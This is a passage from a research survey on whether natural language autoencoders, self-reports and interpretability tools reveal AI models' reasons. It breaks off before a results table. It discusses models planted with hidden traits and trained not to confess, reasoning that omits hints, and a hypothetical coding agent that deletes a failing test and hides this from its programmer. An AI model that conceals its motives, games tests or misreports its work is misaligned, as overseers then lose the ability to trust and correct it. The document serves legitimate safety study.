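In the rabbit and reward experiments, editing the explanation changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld argue that this evidence came from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They add that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" shows that some state affects the choice of number, but that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

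In an earlier test that bears on the argument, the developers deleted claims from explanations one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, which suggests that reconstruction depends to some degree on whether the claims are true. But deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer from this that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim comes to the right region of activations, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy. All the claims were about the input text and none were about the model's aims, so the experiment is compatible with Šekrst and Geld's argument but does not test the part that matters most for motives.

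One partial reply to their example is that training may remove a clause that does nothing for the reconstruction, because explanations have a limited length. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary used in the warm start. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of explanations within 200 steps. The clauses that remain in a finished NLA's explanations are therefore probably of some use to the reconstructor, though a clause can be useful without being true.

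Zhang and Turner also showed that an NLA can have a high FVE when nearly all its claims are false. They told Claude to write false summaries and trained an NLA on them. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained on normal summaries, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong. Claude's false summaries still tended to quote the last word correctly, and that may have carried much of the information. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The experiment used a small model and a modest amount of training data, and the normal NLA was also very unreliable, but the result still rules out treating a high FVE as a sign that an NLA's claims are true.

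### Changing one claim at a time

Deleting a claim from an explanation changes how accurate it is, but also makes it less specific. Two researchers instead replaced a single claim with a false one, so the explanation stayed equally detailed.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested an NLA's explanations with its own reconstructor. For each activation, the paper compared the NLA's explanation with explanations of activations from other conversations. The correct explanation produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, the original produced the closer one only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is not clearly better than chance. This is close to what Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict, even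 though the test concerned claims about the conversation, which should be easy cases.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, made similar changes to 1,517 specific claims in explanations from an NLA that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing the explanations made little difference, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject. The 2% is a lower limit, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A crude correction for that would raise the figure to about 7%.

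A false claim can also help the reconstructor because the verbalizer and reconstructor have come to use it as a code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose facts were fully known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed false wordings that the reconstruction depended on. When he used a separately trained reconstructor, these wordings largely stopped helping, while true claims still helped. Researchers have so far found little sign of such codes in full-sized NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating explanations into French or shuffling their points reduced the FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï found that rewriting them with another model made little difference.

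### Do better reconstructions mean fewer inventions?

Longer training did not make the tools' claims more accurate in two studies, even though true claims help the reconstruction more than false ones on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. In Zhang and Turner's normal NLA, the share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

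Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested explanations across several models by having a language model split each one into separate claims and check them against the source text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. When they trained NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as the FVE rose.

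The same explanations were still informative. A judge shown only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation that contains an invented surname may still correctly indicate that a surname comes next.

These figures count claims that go beyond the text, and some of those claims might be true of the model. For example, if the model had silently concluded that a user was lying, and the text didn't imply it, an explanation that reported this conclusion would count as unsupported. The figures therefore show how readily NLAs make specific claims that the text doesn't support, which is all anyone can check, but not how often NLAs are wrong about what a model is thinking.

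### Changing the training

Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and an explanation correctly indicates that it is horizontal. That rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no better single guess than before. If every activation has length 1 and the average of the remaining candidates is μ, the smallest possible average error is

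2 − 2‖μ‖

which is 2 both with and without the explanation. The verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation together with the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy version lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the original was horizontal now helps. The share of claims that the text did not support fell in all three models they trained:

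| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as informative as before. Most of their claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward doesn't require support from the text either.

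At the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing used a judge that rewarded the verbalizer for verifiably true claims and penalized it for false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. They kept this phase short because the explanations became vague and hedged when it lasted longer. But the judge can only check what is in the text, so this reward teaches a verbalizer to describe the input, which the researcher already has.

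*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system that turns the activation back into text without access to the question, then has a separate model answer from that text. This prevents the question from shaping the text. But a perfect reconstruction would be the original input, and Li and colleagues' baseline could have answered from that.

Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test that was closer to a test of causes. They marked the right answer on 30 multiple-choice questions, then marked a wrong answer the same way on the next one. When the model answered wrongly, they asked whether the mark had misled it, and reran the question without the mark to find out. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances.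 If so, an explanation of one activation will not be enough to establish a cause, however good the translation is.

Dingeto's solution is to train the target model instead of the verbalizer. His method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to the target during its own training and adds their error to the usual loss:

total loss = error in predicting text + w × error of the predictors

This pushes the target to store chosen facts in a form that a probe can read, and w sets how strongly. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, new verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time, up from nearly zero. An independent probe did better, ranking true claims above false ones 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it.

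RECAP works only for content that someone has chosen in advance and can label correctly. Dingeto used facts in stories and words in a text. A model's aims are much harder to label, for the same reason that Chalmers could not find training data for a probe of goals.

### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, recommend reading the explanations for themes rather than believing each sentence, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and treating the result as a hypothesis to check by other means. They argue that an unprompted explanation is better evidence than an oracle's answer, because no question has suggested what to look for. An unprompted explanation can also point to something investigators might not think to ask about, such as whether the model took an English speaker for a Russian.

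Their data support this advice for claims about the text. Zhang and Turner report that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details were. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but included a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared at some of the nine preceding tokens.

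Recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer reads all of them. If the verbalizer tends to describe the deletion of a failing test as concealment, it will probably do so at every token of the command. Šekrst and Geld also object that the advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a hypothesis about a rhyme or faulty training data, but they usually have no known answer to compare with a hypothesis about a hidden aim in a model on the market.

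Even then, researchers can still intervene on the model. Suppose an NLA's explanations of our coding agent repeatedly mention an outdated file and hiding a failure from the programmer. The researcher can read the test file to see whether it is marked as superseded. To test the claim about hiding, she could change "hiding the failure" to "reporting the failure" in the explanations, steer the agent with the difference, and see whether it now tells the programmer about the failing test. As a control, she should also steer with a similarly sized edit to an unrelated claim. If only the edit about hiding makes the agent more open, she has evidence that the state contributed to its silence. She would still need to vary the situation to find out whether the agent was trying to keep the programmer from learning of the failure or had merely left it out of a short report.

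## Does a model know its own workings better than an outside observer does?

A researcher who wonders why the coding agent deleted a failing test could ask the agent instead of examining its activations. Suppose the agent answers that the file was out of date. That answer deserves special weight only if the agent has self-access, and testing for self-access requires comparing the agent with an outside observer. Psychologists began making similar comparisons between people and outside observers in the 1970s.

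### How people explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson collected experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In the one with identical products mentioned earlier, shoppers compared pairs of nylon stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

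In another experiment, participants read a file about a job applicant, judged her, and said how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The two groups gave very similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain themselves with general theories about why people act, and that their explanations are correct when the theory happens to apply to them.

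People will even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they justified the choice, and some pointed to a feature that only the face they had been given had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

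The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we always learn about our own beliefs and decisions by interpreting ourselves, using the same faculty we use on other people. We have more evidence in our own case, such as inner speech and mental images, but we don't observe our beliefs and decisions directly.

Smith and Miller (1978) replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that Nisbett and Wilson had overstated their case. Many of the experiments compared groups under different conditions, and each participant experienced only one condition, so it is not surprising that participants could not report a difference only the experimenter could see. Smith and Miller also objected that the theory was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any accurate report to a lucky guess. They thought psychologists should ask when people have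 access to their mental processes, not whether they do.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave a partial answer in *Verbal Reports as Data*. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report fairly accurately what they are attending to, because it is still in short-term memory. If asked afterwards why they acted, they often have to infer the answer. A shopper may know that she was looking at the knit of the stockings without knowing whether it affected her choice.

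### Guessing the temperature

A model can also describe itself correctly without any self-access. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), discuss a model that wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. The temperature, T, controls how adventurously the software picks the next token from the scores that the network has produced:

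probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

If only two tokens are available, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 88% of the time when the temperature T is 0.5, 73% when T is 1 and 62% when T is 2. Comşa and Shanahan were willing to describe the model's judgement as introspection in a lightweight sense, because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement.

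Song and colleagues suspected that the model was only judging the style of its sentence. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second study, each model judged the temperature used for sentences that it or other models had written. No model did better than chance, and none judged its own temperature more accurately than another model's.

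The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so nothing inside the network records the setting. A model could still have an advantage over outsiders, because it recomputes its own probabilities for each word as it processes its sentence, and it could detect that the software had picked words to which it gave low probability. Song and colleagues found no sign that the models did this. We can infer little from their result about states that the network does compute, such as a plan for the end of a line.

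Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in experiments where models predicted labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that they could no longer be inferred from the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

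### Training a rival

In the standard test for self-access, researchers record how model A behaves in many situations, then train both A and another model, B, on these records to predict A's behaviour. They then ask both models to predict what A would do in new situations. If A does better, it may be using information that the records do not contain. The researchers should also reverse the roles, because A might simply be better at predicting.

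The scores in this table are invented. In every row, someone who always guessed the most common answer would be right 50% of the time.

| Invented result | A predicts A | B predicts A | B predicts B | A predicts B | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model leads on itself | 70% | 55% | 68% | 54% | Both may have self-access |
| A leads on both | 70% | 55% | 58% | 66% | A is the better predictor |
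| Nobody leads | 70% | 70% | 68% | 69% | The records explain the success |
| All score below 50% | 48% | 40% | 47% | 39% | Neither has learned enough to tell |

When A leads on both, a researcher who looked only at predictions of A would see a 15-point lead and might mistake it for self-access.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Looking Inward*, on models that are now old. A typical question asked the model what the second character of its completion would be if it had to complete a certain sentence. It had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. After training, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples did not close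 the gap in predicting Llama, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were about GPT-4o. After this training, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally how they would complete the sentence and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review or the name of a character in a story they would write, because a model can't compute a long text in one step. Self-simulation would be a kind of self-access, but it would reveal only what the model would do, not why. A researcher could find out the same thing by giving the model the sentence to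 complete.

One of their tasks, which was closer to a question about reasons, had the models predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o predicted Llama's (76.5%). Later researchers cite the study both for and against self-access, depending on which task they have in mind.

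Even a clear lead can have another explanation. Song, Hu and Mahowald point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. Model A might learn its own habits quickly from examples because they suit a network like A, without drawing on its internal states. Researchers can check for this by using a close relative of A as the outsider.

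### Can models learn to explain themselves?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, and other models including some related to it, to answer three kinds of question about the original: which texts activate a feature, how patching an activation would change the output, and whether removing a hint such as "Hint: B" would change the answer to a multiple-choice question. They determined the correct answers by experiment.

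When Qwen3-8B was the original model, its trained copy gave exactly the right answer about hints 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On patching, the copy scored 64.0% and Llama scored 54.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 8.9% on hints and 5.0% on patching, so it could not have given reliable answers to a user who simply asked.

The result was different for feature descriptions, where a copy of the original model did better than an unrelated model but no better than closely related ones. With Llama-3.1-8B as the original, a judge scored the descriptions from its own copy at 76.2 out of 100. Those from the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, those from the chat version of Llama 3.1 scored 77.1, and those from the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. In this task the explainer receives the feature as input, as a verbalizer does, and having similar activations to the original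 seems to be what helps it read the feature.

Training a model to explain itself raises an awkward problem, because the training can change the behaviour that the model is learning to explain. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, turned this into an experiment. They trained models on explanations of their original behaviour and added a penalty for drifting away from it:

total loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

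The trained model's behavior still differed somewhat from the original's. Suppose the original model answered A when a hint suggested A, and B without the hint. According to the training label, removing the hint would change the answer from A to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, the label is out of date, and an accurate explanation would be that removing the hint changes nothing. Such cases can show whether the model repeats the label or describes its current behavior.

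Where the two conflicted, the explanations matched current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements about a user's story, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the models explained their old behaviour better than their new behaviour. Qwen still tracked its own behaviour when all its training labels came from Llama, although the two models' correct labels agreed in only 53% of cases. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

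Guo and colleagues also patched activations and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that a model's account of what influenced it can depend on the same internal states as its behaviour. But the study compares two behaviours that one model might be describing. It doesn't run the standard test, which compares how two models describe the same behaviour, so an outsider with enough examples of the new behaviour might explain it just as well.

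### A broader test finds no advantage

A planted hint is a very simple cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead used causes that an automated investigator had found in ordinary conversations. In one conversation, a model misdescribed a function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

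They then ran the standard test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one copy of each model on 23,944 claims about itself, such as whether renaming the inputs would change its answer, and another copy on the same number of claims about the other model. On more than a thousand new claims about each model, the copy trained on claims about itself did no better than the other model. All four trained copies came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had read only the transcript and had no special training.

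Li, Guo and colleagues had found a large self-advantage in these same two models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that more training data is needed when the causes are varied. A model might have to learn its general habits from examples before it can gain anything from its internal states.

Another possible reason is the length of the answers. In the experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, the model had to predict a single token, which it could perhaps simulate internally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked how an edit would affect the content of whole written responses, which would be much harder to simulate. That fits with how Binder and colleagues' models failed on reviews and stories, though it doesn't explain why those models had no advantage with hints.

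*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. However, this ability did not carry over straightforwardly from one model or task to another. For questions about what influenced a realistic answer, the most direct comparison so far found no advantage for either the model or the outside observer.

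### Injecting a thought

Researchers can also put a known state into a model and test whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steered Claude models along a direction for a single word, such as "bread", in a conversation unrelated to that word. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one.

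Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the word, then named the concept correctly. Saying "bread" alone would have proved little, because the steering itself makes that word more likely. He also checked that the injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In one of many odd failures, it denied detecting anything when "ocean" was injected, but added that the ocean remained calm.

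Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models with 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues used disturbances that did not represent a concept and so could not push the model towards a particular word. They either set random entries of the activations to zero, which is called dropout, or added random noise, and asked the model whether anyone had disturbed the sentence.

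| Study | What the researchers injected | Reports when it was present | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | One of 50 words | About 20%, noticed and named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | One of 500 concepts | 10.8% noticed | 0% |
| The same model with its refusal direction removed | One of 500 concepts | 63.8% noticed | 7.3% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, eight open models | Dropout or noise | At the strongest usable setting, at least 66.0% (dropout) and 95.9% (noise) in most models | At most 12.6% |

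False alarms matter as much as detections. Before its later stages of training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, and it learned to tell the difference only afterwards. In another model, OLMo, whose developers published every stage of its training, the ability appeared with training that compares preferred answers with rejected ones. Removing the refusal direction probably helped because developers teach models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses true reports.

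Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Some features just after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts in later layers, so a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald go further in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), arguing that models detect that something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept.

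Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are detecting an intervention at all. In Lindsey's experiment, a model's activations were unusual on exactly the trials when somebody had altered them. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered the activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. They also point out that a one-line program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold. The program would be reliable without representing its own state.

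The detections depend on something inside the model that its text doesn't show, so they are evidence of a limited kind of self-access. But they are little evidence that a model can identify its reasons for acting. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't belong in the conversation, but an agent's actual reason for deleting a file would fit with everything else it was computing, so there may be nothing unusual for it to notice.

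### Did you mean to say that?

One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a test of intentions. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of that word into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional.

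The text was the same both times, so the model does not judge from the text alone. It seems to check whether its earlier activations fitted the word. But Lindsey had written the word in both cases. The model took responsibility for an output it had not produced, much as Johansson and colleagues' participants defended a face they had not chosen. An internal state contributed to the model's report, but the report was still wrong about where the word came from.

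Lindsey warns that other details in such reports may be made up. A model that correctly names an injected concept may add that it felt intense or seemed to come from outside, but the experiment checks only whether the model noticed an injection and named it correctly. A researcher who gets a long explanation from the coding agent should likewise not assume that one accurate detail means the rest is accurate.

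### Written reasoning as self-report

Models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this chain of thought is the self-report users see most often. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, it looks more like thinking aloud than explaining oneself afterwards. It is also more than a report, since the text becomes input that the model may use to reach its answer.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for it. The researchers read 426 such explanations and found one that mentioned the pattern.

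Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The reasoning can mislead a reader without including any false statements. It can list real considerations and leave out the one that decided the answer, as the shoppers did when they talked about the stockings.

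Hints are artificial, but similar failures occur without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered yes both times and produced an argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict, even from the written reasoning.

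In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that a model's explanations can reveal how it makes decisions. If they do, they should help someone predict what the model will do when the details of the question change. The researchers had other models make these predictions with and without the explanations. Explanations from every model they studied raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, which would raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example. Written reasoning gave the same overall result as explanations addressed to the user.

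The two kinds of finding are compatible. Hint experiments test an influence chosen because a model is likely to leave it out of its explanation, while Mayne and colleagues measured how useful explanations were across many ordinary decisions. Explanations can be informative on average and still omit the fact that an investigator most needs. Explanations that improve prediction also don't by themselves show that a model has special access to its own workings. To show that, they would have to improve prediction more than another model's explanations of the same answers.

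*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. A model asked the same question twice can give different answers and explanations, so a single mismatch proves little. Asking for an explanation can also change how well the model performs the task. Researchers can allow for both by running each version of a question many times, with and without the request for an explanation.

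A researcher could also run the standard test on the coding agent. She would collect many sessions in which it deleted a file and ask it, after each one, whether it would have done the same if the comment had called the file current. She would then rerun each session with the comment changed to check the answer. If the agent's answers were more accurate than those of another model trained on the same sessions, she would have some reason to trust what it says about its grounds. To test what it says about its motive, she could ask whether it would still have deleted the file if the programmer already knew about the failing test. On present evidence, the other model would probably do about as well.

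## Does reading a model's internals help predict what it would have done?

A researcher could read the coding agent's activations, rather than ask the agent, to predict whether it would still have deleted the failing test if the comment had marked the file as current. If the activations show her the agent's reasons, she should predict this better than someone who has only the transcript.

### Explanations as predictions

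*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this standard *counterfactual simulatability*. A person sees a model's input, its output and an explanation, then tries to infer what the model would do with a different input. A good explanation is general, meaning it helps people predict what the model would do with other inputs, and precise, meaning those predictions match what the model does. "I deleted the file because that seemed best" is not general, since nobody could use it to infer what the model would do with another file.

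*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. A predictor P first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and the changed input x′. It then sees the explanation e as well:

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

If the predictor is correct on 70 of 100 changed inputs without the explanations and 78 with them, the explanations raise its accuracy by eight percentage points. If it is correct on 70 both times, the explanations added nothing useful to the transcript, however convincing they sounded.

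Whether an explanation passes this test doesn't settle what the agent's ground was. Suppose the agent had two grounds for deleting a file, each sufficient by itself: the file was out of date, and no program used it. Changing the comment would not prevent the deletion, even though the comment supplied one of the grounds. An explanation can also predict well by luck. If all the outdated files are in one folder, "the agent deletes files in that folder" will predict just as well until someone moves a file.

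### Finding a planted trait

Researchers have more often tested interpretability tools with *auditing games*. One group trains a model, called a *model organism*, to have a hidden trait, and investigators who don't know the trait try to find it. The first group can check the investigators' answer because it planted the trait.

The model that answered "chocolate" when asked for a soup ingredient comes from the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. It was then taught to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams of human investigators discovered the hidden objective.

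The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but their success depended heavily on access to the training data. In a later version of the game, AI agents played the investigators. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder mainly gave the agents a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

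A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 models. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they used two kinds of training data (documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it) and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could name ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right.

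With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions did not involve the models' internals. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. The rate was 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the target had to begin its answer with chosen words.

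Tools that used the internals helped only with some models. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For those trained on conversations, it stayed at about 34%. For models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Steering the target towards honesty was harmful overall, because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

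The tools made a large difference in a few cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though it succeeded in 15 with each of two methods that didn't use the internals. In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

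### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploited reward-model biases and gave an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They had trained the NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents. The agent had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, which was that the model knew those habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

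Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder showed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

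This is the best evidence so far that a tool can find a planted motive in the activations. The agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts, and an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. An agent that could search only the early training documents also did well without an NLA, because it usually searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

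The verbalizer was a copy of the model organism, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Li and colleagues showed that a verbalizer can report facts that it has learned and the target has not. Here the target had learned about the study too, so the explanations were right about what it had learned. But they don't establish that this knowledge made the model suggest chocolate. When Lindsey and colleagues traced that answer, they found only a weak path from the reward-model features to the word "chocolate".

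### Mistakes that nobody planted

A planted trait may be much easier to find than the reason for an ordinary mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who found no sign of self-access in their models, therefore also tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system for finding such behaviour, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. A target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
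2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An agent tries to find the cause by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

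The error that nearly disappeared when an investigator renamed a function's inputs came from this system. A user had asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. The function multiplies max by a random fraction that is at least 0 and less than 1, rounds the result down, and adds min. If max is 10 and min is 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

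Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, but in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded cases in between. Renaming the numbers changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit was true. The false claims were hard to dismiss as implausible because they came from edits that the agent had selected as promising enough to test.

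Another AI agent, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The baseline predictor saw only the transcript and the claim. The others could also consult one of three tools (an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder) up to five times. The target models were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B.

The main score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

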